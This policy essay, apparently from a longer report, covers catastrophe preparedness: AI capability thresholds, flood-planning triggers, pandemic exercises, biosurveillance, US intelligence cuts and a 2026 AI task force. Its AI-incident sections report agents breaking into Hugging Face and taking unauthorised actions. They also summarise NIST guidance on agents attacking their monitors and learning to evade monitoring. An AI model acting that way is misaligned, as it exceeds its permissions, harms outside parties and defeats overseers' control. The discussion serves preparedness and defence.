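Several AI companies test each new model for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards if it reaches a level they have defined. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for one at the "Critical" level. In cyber security, a critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

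In February 2026, OpenAI treated a newly launched model as High in cyber security for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it declared that another model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the highest level on its scale. It began releasing the model two days later but restricted the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI had not promised to stop at the Critical level, and the threshold instead changed who could use which of the model's functions.

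These thresholds are more specific than most government warnings, and they have led to restrictions. Their weakness is that the same company defines them, runs the tests and chooses the response, and it loses money if it delays a release. Outside checks are new. According to Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio described its review of the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as the first of its kind. Only a regulator could make a company act on the errors a reviewer finds in its reasoning.

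### Planning around the Thames

Flood planners have more experience with triggers than anyone in AI or biosecurity. The Environment Agency adopted the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 to protect London from rising seas. Because the sea may rise a little or a lot this century, the plan's designers drew up several sequences of measures instead of choosing one forecast. The measures include raising river walls, improving the existing Thames Barrier and eventually building a new one downstream. The designers then estimated how much sea-level rise each sequence could handle. Planners call such a set of sequences, with conditions for moving from one to another, an adaptive pathway.

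The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the condition of the defences, and regularly reviews the plan. The 2023 revision brought forward the date for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and set a 2040 deadline for deciding what to do about the barrier. Meanwhile, planners protect the land that future defences might need so that a later government can still choose to build them.

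The method depends on deciding before the defences reach their limit, because building takes time:

decision point = limit − (yearly change × years needed to act)

If the defences can cope with a rise of 100 centimetres and a new barrier takes 30 years to build, a government facing a rise of 1 centimetre a year has to decide whether to build it by the time the sea has risen 70 centimetres. If the sea rises twice as fast, the government has to decide by 40 centimetres.

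AI leaves much less time to act. About seven months passed between OpenAI's first High model in cyber security and its first Critical one. If lawmakers needed two years to pass a law for critical models, they would have had to start about 17 months before the first High model to have it ready for the first Critical one. A trigger at either level would have been too late for that law, but it could still have worked for a faster measure, such as a restriction that officials had drafted beforehand and could issue in a week.

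### How triggers fail

Some thresholds are too hard to measure. In May 2025 Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model the stronger protections that it had reserved for models able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had this ability, though it hadn't established that it did. Governments could be similarly cautious and act when testers can't show that a model is below the threshold. The drawback is that safeguards will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

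A trigger may also measure the wrong thing. In 2009 several European governments had contracts that required them to buy pandemic vaccine once the World Health Organization declared its highest level of alert. The level depended on how widely a virus had spread, not on how ill it made people. That year's swine flu was mild but had spread widely enough to meet the definition, so governments were committed to buying far more vaccine than they used.

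People can move a threshold as they approach it. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it revised its policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. The companies' argument is reasonable, since one developer's pause may achieve little if the others continue. But each promise then depends on what the least careful company does. A rule that applied to all of them would remove this problem. Requiring companies to publish their reasons for any change before a model reaches the threshold would at least make a convenient revision easier to spot.

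Harm can also come before a warning threshold is declared crossed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, weeks before the company declared that any model had reached the Critical level. A test of ability does not measure whether a system will stay within its instructions, and a model below the top threshold can still break into a company. The first observable sign of an engineered virus could be patients in hospital, and officials would then depend on their response plans. Mirror life is the extreme case. If Kalra and colleagues are right that there may be no reliable warning signs, the only useful trigger for action would be an earlier step, such as building a mirror ribosome.

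### What early rules cost

The general objection to acting early is that early rules preserve early mistakes. The Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog on technology policy, criticised writers who want governments to regulate AI "early and often". The essay *Mirror Life* draws on the biotechnology writer Alexander Titus, who argues that imagined disasters led to calls for bans on gene splicing, modified crops and synthetic cells. He says the disasters never happened, while the technologies brought benefits.

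The history of insulin partly supports him. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert was competing to make bacteria produce human insulin. The American guidelines required such strict containment for its human DNA that the team flew to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, where the experiment failed because of contamination. The company Genentech succeeded that year with a gene it had built from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not cover. The guidelines had put a heavy burden on only one of the two methods, and the bacterium turned out to be harmless. Still, patients could buy the insulin by 1982, so the delay to medicine was small.

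Titus's record of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because scientists' precautions may have prevented some disasters, and nobody can count those. Early accidents with the technologies he describes would also probably have been local, while the fear about mirror bacteria is that it could be too late to act after the first accident. His argument works better against broad rules. The American ban on virus research covers experiments that could lead to vaccines, so a mistake in that ban might cause deaths that nobody would notice. A ban on mirror bacteria that doesn't cover mirror molecules would give up few benefits.

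Officials can limit the damage from a mistaken rule by giving it an expiry date or a fixed review. The 2026 research policy, for example, requires a review at least every four years. Officials also need to know what evidence would justify lifting a rule, and to fund the search for it. For mirror life, speakers at the National Academies workshop proposed testing how immune systems react to individual mirror proteins, in animals or in laboratory-grown tissue. These experiments would not require building a mirror organism, and they could show fairly cheaply whether the 2024 warning was right about the immune system.

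## Exercises, contingency plans and the capacity to respond

Officials can rehearse for a disaster they fail to prevent by holding a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. This costs far less than a full-scale exercise, where crews put on protective suits and move pretend patients, but it shows only what people say they would do.

### How an exercise works

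The organisers first decide what to test, such as whether the health ministry and the transport ministry agree on who can close an airport. They then write a scenario that forces the players to make that decision. Each player has a role, often their own job, and gets only the information someone in that role would have.

During the exercise a facilitator introduces new events, called injects, such as a hospital reporting its fortieth patient or a neighbouring country closing its border. Some injects depend on what the players have already decided, so delaying a decision can have consequences. Afterwards the players discuss what went wrong while they still remember it, and the organisers write a report. Ideally the report names someone to fix each problem and sets a deadline. British officials skipped this step after rehearsing a MERS outbreak in 2016.

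Exercises are useful for exposing disagreements that people didn't know they had. Two departments may each believe that the other orders masks, and this can go unnoticed in a written plan for years. A facilitator can quickly discover this by asking who signs the order.

An exercise can't show how likely a disaster is, because the organisers choose the scenario, such as which virus spreads and how deadly it is. Success in an exercise is also weak evidence that a plan works. A plan that fails in one emergency out of five would pass three perfectly realistic exercises in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Organisers can also intervene when an exercise goes badly for the plan. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002, the general playing the enemy sank much of the US fleet with a surprise attack. The controllers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do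 next.

### Dark Winter and Clade X

In June 2001 the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three partner organisations ran an exercise called Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and other former officials played his National Security Council. Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox in three American cities. The players met three times over two days to simulate about two weeks of the epidemic.

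The participants had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country and soon ran short. They also lacked basic facts, such as how many people had been exposed and where, and they argued about whether states or the federal government should control travel. By the last meeting, the scenario had reached 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths. The organisers projected that without effective controls the fourth generation of infections would bring 3 million cases.

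That projection assumed that each patient infected ten others. Starting from 3,000 people infected in the attack, three more generations of infection at that rate produce 3 million cases. But later that year, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach used historical outbreaks to estimate in *Nature* that a smallpox patient would infect between 3.5 and 6 people in a population without immunity. At a rate of four, the same calculation gives 192,000 cases. The vaccine shortage was real at either rate, so Dark Winter was better evidence about the stockpile than about the size of an epidemic.

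The United States later bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American. The exercise may have helped persuade officials, but the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed would have helped too.

Clade X, a one-day exercise that Johns Hopkins ran in Washington in May 2018, simulated a pandemic caused by an engineered virus. In the scenario, a group that wanted to shrink the human population had combined a mild respiratory virus with parts of Nipah, a much deadlier one. Former senior officials and a serving member of Congress played the president's advisers. After 20 simulated months, about 150 million people had died worldwide and there was still no vaccine. The organisers recommended, among other things, that the United States learn to make vaccines for new diseases in months instead of years, and that governments agree on how to oversee research that could start a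 pandemic.

The scenario's assumption about vaccines proved too pessimistic for Covid, which emerged soon afterwards. Regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But scientists had been studying other coronaviruses for years, and an attacker might choose a virus they know less well.

Planners can vary the disease between exercises to avoid preparing for only one. Britain's national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025, Pegasus, used an invented enterovirus, whereas Exercise Cygnus had used flu.

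### Rehearsing an AI emergency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry at a Microsoft building in Virginia. According to SecurityWeek, they rehearsed their response to an incident that threatened the security or operation of an AI system or of systems connected to it. CISA drew on the exercise for a guide to sharing information about such incidents, published in January 2025.

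That definition fits attacks on AI systems better than it fits AI systems that misbehave. The model that sent visa applications to the State Department, for example, didn't disable anything. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that finds technology for American intelligence agencies, runs exercises on a wider range of failures. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos after people have used it to judge a video with serious consequences for international relations. A security team might not treat this as an incident, because nobody has broken into anything.

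RAND's *Infinite Potential* series (2025) describes a game called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as the president's senior advisers after cyber attacks have damaged American infrastructure. They don't know at first whether the attacker is a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI system that nobody controls. Their choices depended heavily on who the attacker was, since they could threaten a state but had few ready options against an AI system. RAND concluded that the government needs faster technical analysis of such incidents, sturdier infrastructure and plans agreed in advance.

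The game doesn't show that an AI system could cause such damage, since players could reach those conclusions in a scenario that will never happen. But July's break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the confusion at the start of the game is realistic, because Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI disclosed its role.

### The 2022 Act and its missing exercise

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The Act covers events that could significantly set back human civilisation worldwide or cause extinction. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess these risks over the next 30 years, plan for the worst cases, and test the plan in an exercise.

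The assessment was due within a year, but the Department of Homeland Security published it around the end of October 2024, about ten months late (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). RAND wrote the report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which examined AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably increase further in the coming decade, mainly because of human activities.

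The evidence was much stronger for some risks than for others. Geologists can estimate the chance of the largest kind of supervolcanic eruption at about 1 in 15,000 a year, or 0.2% over 30 years. RAND found strong evidence that natural pandemics would become more common, but little evidence on the chance of a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen causing one. It considered the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. It thought AI could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics. It also thought AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave humans without control over their future.

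RAND then listed ways to reduce each risk. For AI, these included human oversight of important decisions, the ability to withdraw a system that causes harm, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. But the entry for AI under response and recovery is "not applicable", because the ways a disaster might happen are too uncertain.

That is a reasonable objection to writing a detailed plan for one AI scenario, but it doesn't apply to all planning. A hospital that has lost its computers needs paper records and spare generators, whatever caused the failure. The Act takes this approach. As codified in the U.S. Code, it requires planners to allow for the possibility that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help. Their strategy must explain how people would still get basic necessities.

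The government was supposed to add this strategy to its existing emergency plans as an annex, and FEMA was supposed to lead an exercise within a year of the annex being added. But the Act sets no deadline for the annex, so the exercise deadline may never arrive. There is no public record of the annex or the exercise. Both could exist without the public knowing, but citizens and local officials who haven't seen the plan can't follow it.

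FEMA has also had trouble keeping enough staff for ordinary disasters. CBS News' *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"* (2026) reports that during a hurricane rehearsal in May, the agency's acting head said just over 30% of its disaster workforce was available, which he considered normal. The 2025 season had begun with 12% available. Democrats in Congress said FEMA had lost more than 5,000 employees since January 2025 and that nearly half of its 38 top posts were vacant.

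The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) explains that the main US disaster law, the Stafford Act, covers natural disasters, as well as fires, floods and explosions from any cause. An AI system that disabled payment networks might not fit those categories. The president could still order FEMA to coordinate the response, as presidents have done for other incidents outside the Act. However, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) reports that FEMA's new head issued a memorandum in September 2026 that essentially redefined emergency management.

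### Detecting an outbreak

Early detection helps against any epidemic. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 12 days sooner is one-sixteenth the size. Health workers might then have to trace the contacts of 1,000 people instead of 16,000.

The United States has spent a lot of money on detecting biological weapons in the air, with poor results. In 2003 it started BioWatch, a network of air samplers that eventually covered more than 30 areas. The samplers draw air through filters, which technicians usually collect once a day and test for the DNA of a few likely weapons, such as anthrax. Getting a result can take up to 36 hours from the time of a release.

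From 2003 to 2014 BioWatch produced 149 positive results, and officials linked none of them to an attack. Many came from harmless relatives of the dangerous microbes or from microbes that live naturally in the area. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that the department running BioWatch couldn't reliably say how large an attack had to be for BioWatch to detect it. The department had cancelled a faster, automated version the year before.

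Anthrax patients do much better if they get antibiotics before symptoms appear, so a sampler that worked could save many lives. But if every earlier positive result had proved harmless, local officials would have good reason to hesitate over one from a real attack. BioWatch would also probably miss a new virus that spreads from person to person, because its laboratories test only for a set list of microbes.

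Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a national system that could find unfamiliar pathogens too. Laboratories would use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, and look for anything unusual or growing quickly. This method can find a virus only after people are infected, and early in an outbreak the virus makes up a tiny fraction of the material in sewage, so laboratories have to sequence a great deal to find it. The Belfer Center report recommends legal requirements for how much of the country the system covers and how fast it works, and a trust fund that would release emergency money automatically so that local officials wouldn't have to wait for Congress.

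AI could help people search this data. After a public meeting in June 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials and other experts now based at the Atlantic Council, added AI to its list of 15 priority technologies. The commission's paper *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for AI tools that look for unusual patterns across human, animal and plant health records, and for people to be trained in both AI and biodefence before a crisis starts.

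The addendum is more convincing as a list of useful tools than as an account of the threat. It says that AI-redesigned toxic proteins kept their function, but nobody in the Microsoft-led study it cites made the proteins to check. It also cites trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote better plans for obtaining biological weapons when they had AI. But Active Site's trial with novices showed that writing a better plan is easier than carrying it out. The addendum also gives no costs or deadlines, so a budget official couldn't tell which of its proposals to fund first.

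### Vaccines and masks

Masks are useful against almost any pathogen that spreads through the air, because filters catch particles by their physical properties, whatever the pathogen's genetic sequence. Reusable respirators, which have a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters, can last for years in storage or in use. They don't help if they fit badly or people refuse to wear them, and some diseases spread in other ways.

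A vaccine protects people even when they aren't wearing a mask, but usually only against one disease or a few closely related ones. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore recommend preparing prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause an epidemic. Scientists would work out in advance which part of a typical virus in each family to target, then adapt the vaccine when a new member of the family appeared. An attacker could still choose a virus from a family that the prototypes don't cover. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also recommend that major hospitals keep contracts and staff ready for clinical trials, because a new vaccine is of little use until trials show that it works.

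The report proposes a reserve of private companies that would provide the factories, computing power and research staff to make enough vaccine quickly. The reserve is modelled on an arrangement in which American airlines agree to lend aircraft to the military in an emergency.

A contract doesn't guarantee that a factory will work. In 2012 the US government hired Emergent BioSolutions to keep vaccine capacity ready in Baltimore. When covid came, the factory had to make two different vaccines, and in early 2021 workers mixed up ingredients and ruined about 15 million doses. A reserve vaccine factory needs regular orders so that its owner knows it works, just as airlines know their reserve aircraft work because they fly passengers every day.

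### Finding out who did it

Attribution means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who caused it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a reference library of the traces that laboratories leave in the DNA they alter. Investigators could compare a new pathogen with the library, using tools from a research programme that American intelligence has already funded. The Commission also wants AI design tools to mark the sequences they produce.

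Even with a sample, an investigation can take years. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. In 2008, after an army scientist named Bruce Ivins had killed himself, the FBI concluded that he had sent them. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. An engineered virus that had mutated while spreading through several countries would probably be harder to trace.

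The Belfer Center report argues that good defences, including attribution, would deter attackers by making them doubt that an attack would work. Writing about this idea in general, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) argue in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* that denying an attacker success is important but not enough by itself. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents, and a sect that wants the world to end may not care whether investigators identify it. Masks and early detection would still save lives in those cases, so the case for them doesn't depend on deterrence.

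### Backup systems

In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The utilities lost control of their computers, but their equipment could still be operated by hand. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches, and most people had electricity again within hours.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and some hospitals went back to paper. Although no attacker caused the outage, hospitals that had practised working on paper had an advantage.

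Backups of this kind would help after an AI-powered attack, or if an AI system damaged a network on its own. But they cost money every year, so a utility may replace its last manual switch to save on maintenance, and the engineers who knew how to use it eventually retire. A backup can also fail with the main system if both depend on the same cloud company.

### Stopping an AI agent

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) divides preparation into detecting the problem, telling the people who need to act, and containing it. All three depend heavily on AI companies, because a company can see its model's activity and switch off its own servers. Once an AI system is running on other people's computers, the options are much worse, so preparation has to happen before then. In 2025, Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, examined extreme measures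 for that situation, including shutting down the global internet, and found them all likely to be very harmful, ineffective or both.

The voluntary guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published in October 2026 is mostly about this earlier period. It contains ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents, in five stages. National Law Review summarises them:

| Stage | What the company should do |
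|---|---|
| Prepare | Give each agent as little access as possible, be able to stop it quickly, and assess the risk before a training run starts |
| Detect | Watch the model, its software and the network, and keep the monitoring where agents can't interfere with it |
| Respond | Save evidence, shut down the agent, pause similar ones and cancel any passwords it used |
| Recover | Rebuild from clean copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
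| Report | Tell affected outsiders and the government, and share lessons |

Companies already do much of this after an ordinary computer break-in, but other parts are specific to AI. The guidance assumes that agents will often find mistakes in the controls, and it warns that their output may contain attacks on the software that monitors them. Investigators should check facts with humans and with models from a different family, since a model closely related to the one that failed might make the same mistakes.

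Repairing the model can also make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a company punishes a model during training whenever a monitor catches it leaving its test environment, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead of staying inside. Under the guidance, companies should choose repairs that don't have this effect.

NIST's guidance on rogue AI agents is sensible but leaves out most potential victims. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. The guidance tells developers to notify those parties, but it isn't written for a hospital or government office that finds an unknown agent in its systems. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened. The article is by the co-founder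 of a company that sells security services to such victims, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but delays like this one support his argument. The article advises organisations to keep their own logs where an agent can't alter them, which would also help against human intruders.

Some technical problems in responding to AI incidents are unsolved. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants noted that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several online services. An AI system may also behave differently when investigators try to reproduce the incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that agents may act faster than people can respond, which is an argument for automatic shutdown. An automatic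 system will sometimes stop harmless work. Interrupting a training run usually wastes time and money, but stopping an agent that helps run a power grid could cause an accident.

NIST plans to update its general guidance on computer incidents to cover AI, and may add a section on malfunctions and misuse. This follows the federal AI Action Plan's call to include AI in existing emergency procedures (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

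### General or specific preparation?

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. A general programme would cut the damage from every kind of catastrophe by 10%, while a specific one would cut the damage from engineered pandemics by 40% but do nothing about other catastrophes. The specific programme is better only if engineered pandemics account for more than a quarter of the total expected damage (10% ÷ 40%). A government that doesn't know which danger is largest should therefore lean towards the general programme, unless the specific one is much more effective.

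General emergency capacity is not enough for some threats. Extra hospital beds would have little effect on a virus that infected half the population, whereas a vaccine could end the epidemic. Spare generators don't stop an AI agent from copying data. CGSR, the security research centre at Lawrence Livermore, reported from a workshop in April that the United States will need several biosecurity strategies for different sectors (CGSR, 2026).

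Preparing for specific threats has the opposite danger, since vivid scenarios can attract money that would do more good elsewhere. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) criticises policy on unconventional weapons for treating possible threats as plausible ones. Exercises can make this worse, because an official who has spent two days responding to a simulated smallpox outbreak may come away thinking that a real one is likely. Organisers can reduce the problem by testing the same plan against several different disasters and funding whatever was missing in most of them.

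### Danzig's advice

In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security, former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig considered what to do when prediction fails. He was writing mainly about weapons, which the Pentagon may take 20 years to develop and then use for another 30. Planners have to predict what such a weapon will be for, and Danzig argued that they will often be wrong however hard they try. He wanted them to keep predicting but also prepare to be surprised.

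He advised shortening the time between deciding on equipment and having it, and putting off decisions that can wait. He also recommended production lines that can switch products, equipment that can do several jobs, more things built for short-term use, and competition between different approaches.

Much of this applies to pandemics. A factory that can make several vaccines lets officials wait until they know which virus they face. The American covid programme followed Danzig's advice on competition by backing vaccines based on three different technologies. Sanofi, one of the manufacturers, had to delay its vaccine after a weak early result in older people, but other vaccines were ready.

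The same reasoning favours short contracts for AI, since a hospital that signs a ten-year deal for one system is assuming it will still be safe and useful in 2036. It also favours buying from more than one supplier, so that a fault in one model doesn't stop every service at once. The 2022 Act fits this reasoning less well, because after the first assessment it requires a new one only every ten years, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

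Flexibility costs more in a normal year. A factory that switches between products is usually less efficient than one that always makes the same thing, and a second supplier means a second contract to manage. Auditors can see those costs immediately, so an official who follows Danzig's advice may have to spend many years defending what looks like waste before anyone needs the flexibility.

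## Which institutions do the work, and how they are designed

Preparing for a rare disaster can take decades, and few officials stay in one job for that long. A permanent organisation can continue the work after they leave, but how well it does so depends on five design choices.

An institution's mandate is the job that a law or a leader has given it. To do that job, it needs access to the evidence, which for AI and engineered pandemics means both government secrets and the private work of companies. It needs enough independence to reach conclusions its superiors dislike and report them. Money and skilled staff determine how much of the job it can do. It also needs some protection against abolition, because it will look unnecessary in years without a disaster.

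Creating an office by law doesn't guarantee that it will keep its funding or staff. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science. In 1993 the office estimated that an aircraft spraying 100 kilograms of anthrax over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending on the weather. Two years later Congress stopped funding the office and it closed, although the law that created it stayed in force. In 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. The administration that took over in January 2025 didn't formally abolish the office, but by that summer it had hardly any staff.

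The five choices also conflict. An office close to the president can see secret intelligence and get quick decisions, but the president can easily punish it for bad news. A parliamentary committee is much harder for the government to punish, but it rarely sees secret intelligence.

### The 2025 cuts to American intelligence

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation of her office. It had nearly 1,850 employees, according to NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She’s Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office’s Staff*. In a fact sheet, ODNI promised to shrink by nearly half and save at least $700 million a year. Four of the changes affected work on rare or distant dangers:

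| Body | What it did | What changed | ODNI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center | Coordinated intelligence on weapons of mass destruction and biological threats | ODNI reduced it and moved its main functions elsewhere | Duplication, and global health being outside ODNI's core mission |
| Strategic Futures Group | Wrote *Global Trends*, a public forecast published every four years | ODNI closed it | Partisanship |
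| External Research Council | Brought in outsiders as senior advisers | ODNI closed it | Partisanship |
| IARPA | Funded long-term research for the intelligence agencies | Gabbard told it to work on near-term problems | Long-term ideas might never be relevant |

ODNI expected to save about $29 million a year by closing the biosecurity centre, roughly 4% of the promised total savings. For a hypothetical pandemic costing $5 trillion, the centre would have paid for itself by cutting the yearly chance of the pandemic by about 0.0006 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, so this doesn't show that the centre was worth keeping. But the saving is a weak argument for closing it unless somebody else was already doing the same work.

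ODNI argued that the biosecurity centre duplicated the work of the National Intelligence Council, which already followed the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But the council mainly writes assessments, while Congress had made the centre responsible for leading intelligence work on biosecurity and foreign biological threats. The centre had little legal protection, however, because the same section of the law let the president waive the requirement for a centre if he explained to Congress in writing how the work would get done.

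The point about global health is also less convincing than it sounds, because finding out whether a foreign laboratory is building a virus is ordinary intelligence work, even though treating patients abroad is not.

The council was poorly placed to take on more work. Gabbard had dismissed its two leaders in May 2025. By the time she announced her resignation a year later, the CIA had stopped contributing to some of the council's assessments, according to Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI*. The two agencies had quarrelled over a task force created by Gabbard, which the CIA accused of bypassing the normal rules for sharing and declassifying secrets. ODNI said that it still worked with the CIA every day. Beth Sanner, a former deputy director of national intelligence, warned that agencies fall back on their own channels when ODNI fails to remove obstacles between them,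 which leads to intelligence failures.

### The end of *Global Trends*

US intelligence agencies had published *Global Trends* since the late 1990s, usually in the first months of a president's term. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) cancelled the 2025 edition and disbanded the group that wrote it. ODNI claimed that the draft violated professional standards and promoted a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

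Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the Global Trends report had ever pursued a political agenda. He said the United States could be unprepared for threats such as climate change without it, according to SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials told the New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels.

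Outsiders can't settle this argument without reading the draft. But ODNI's complaint is odd, because disagreeing with a president's priorities is not an analytic flaw. A twenty-year forecast would be little use if it could never suggest that the government was worrying about the wrong things.

The loss to the country is harder to judge. American hospitals ran short of masks in 2020 despite the 2008 edition's warning about a coronavirus. But anyone could read the report and check its forecasts later, which isn't true of most intelligence work. To revive the report, a new administration would have to hire a team and give it months to collect evidence.

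The change at IARPA may matter more. The agency paid for the four-year tournament that produced the superforecasters, and for tools that detect engineered DNA. Neither would have solved an intelligence agency's problem within a year. Long-term research often fails, so ODNI's objection has some merit. But agencies can buy near-term tools from companies, and few companies would pay for years of research into whether anyone can forecast wars.

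### What the new director has changed

Gabbard left in June 2026, citing her husband's illness. Bill Pulte, a housing official with no experience in national security, replaced her temporarily and cut the staff further, announcing a 30% reduction on 28 July (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). Jay Clayton, the permanent replacement, therefore took over an office whose authority was at a historic low, according to *Acting director of national intelligence says leadership transition will begin Monday* (Jaramillo, 2026). Jaramillo also found broad agreement between the parties that ODNI had grown too large, so Congress seems unlikely to restore it to its old size.

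At his swearing-in on 3 August, Clayton said that nobody should use the agencies' work for political purposes (Guldogan, 2026, *Jay Clayton sworn in as 9th US director of national intelligence*). By October he had begun to return the office to its traditional functions, removing a team that declassified documents and dismissing or reassigning senior officials (Palmer, 2026, *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*). The team had repeatedly clashed with the CIA. He also resumed briefings to Congress that had stopped under Gabbard, according to Interfax's Russian summary of a New York Times report (*NYT сообщила о реформах в Нацразведке США для восстановления традиционных функций*). In November he was asking some dismissed employees to come back (Political Wire, 2026, *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*).

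None of these reported changes revived the Strategic Futures Group, the External Research Council or the old biosecurity centre. But if they lead the CIA to trust Clayton's office enough to contribute fully to the council's assessments again, those on biological threats should improve too.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, after break-ins by AI agents that summer and a voluntary agreement with AI companies. Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The task force reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal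 personnel office.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Under the charter, the group is supposed to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them. If that period began at the meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027.

Trump wants the task force to keep the United States in the lead and also to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. A safety rule that slows down American companies might serve the second aim but damage the first. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The task force could avoid some of this conflict by first looking for measures that take companies little time, such as prompt incident reports.

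It could have excellent access to information. Clayton can see secret intelligence on foreign AI programmes, the FTC can require American companies to hand over documents, and Michael is building the incident-reporting system. Kupor could make it easier to hire technical staff, which may be the most useful thing a personnel director can do for AI safety.

The group will need that help, because none of its four leaders is an AI researcher or a biologist. Kupor was a managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in AI companies, and Michael was a senior executive at Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Both probably understand technology companies better than most officials do, but they may also find it easier to imagine how a rule would hurt such a company than how an accident would harm everyone else.

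The task force has commissioned a report from the President's science advisers. Stan lists its three subjects as cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The Director of National Intelligence is therefore dealing with biosecurity again, about fourteen months after his office cut its biosecurity centre. To find out what foreign laboratories are doing, the advisers would depend on analysts whose coordinating body has shrunk.

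The Justice Department announced its own AI group on 5 November, with members from the FBI and the department's national security division. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the main contact with Clayton's task force. Prosecutors may have to notify the group when they want to open an investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. National Law Review notes that this could slow cases down and give companies' lawyers another place to make their arguments. But it should also stop two offices from investigating the same incident without knowing about each other.

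The task force has so far concentrated on using existing law, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). It has also asked companies for promises with deadlines. At the meeting on 3 December, companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. Both dates fall before the task force's own deadline, so Clayton could check whether the companies kept their promises before recommending how much to rely on voluntary ones.

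The president created the Super Intelligence Force and can abolish it at any time. This may matter less for a temporary group than for a testing laboratory. But someone will have to carry out its recommendations after February, and the government hasn't yet chosen a permanent body to do so.

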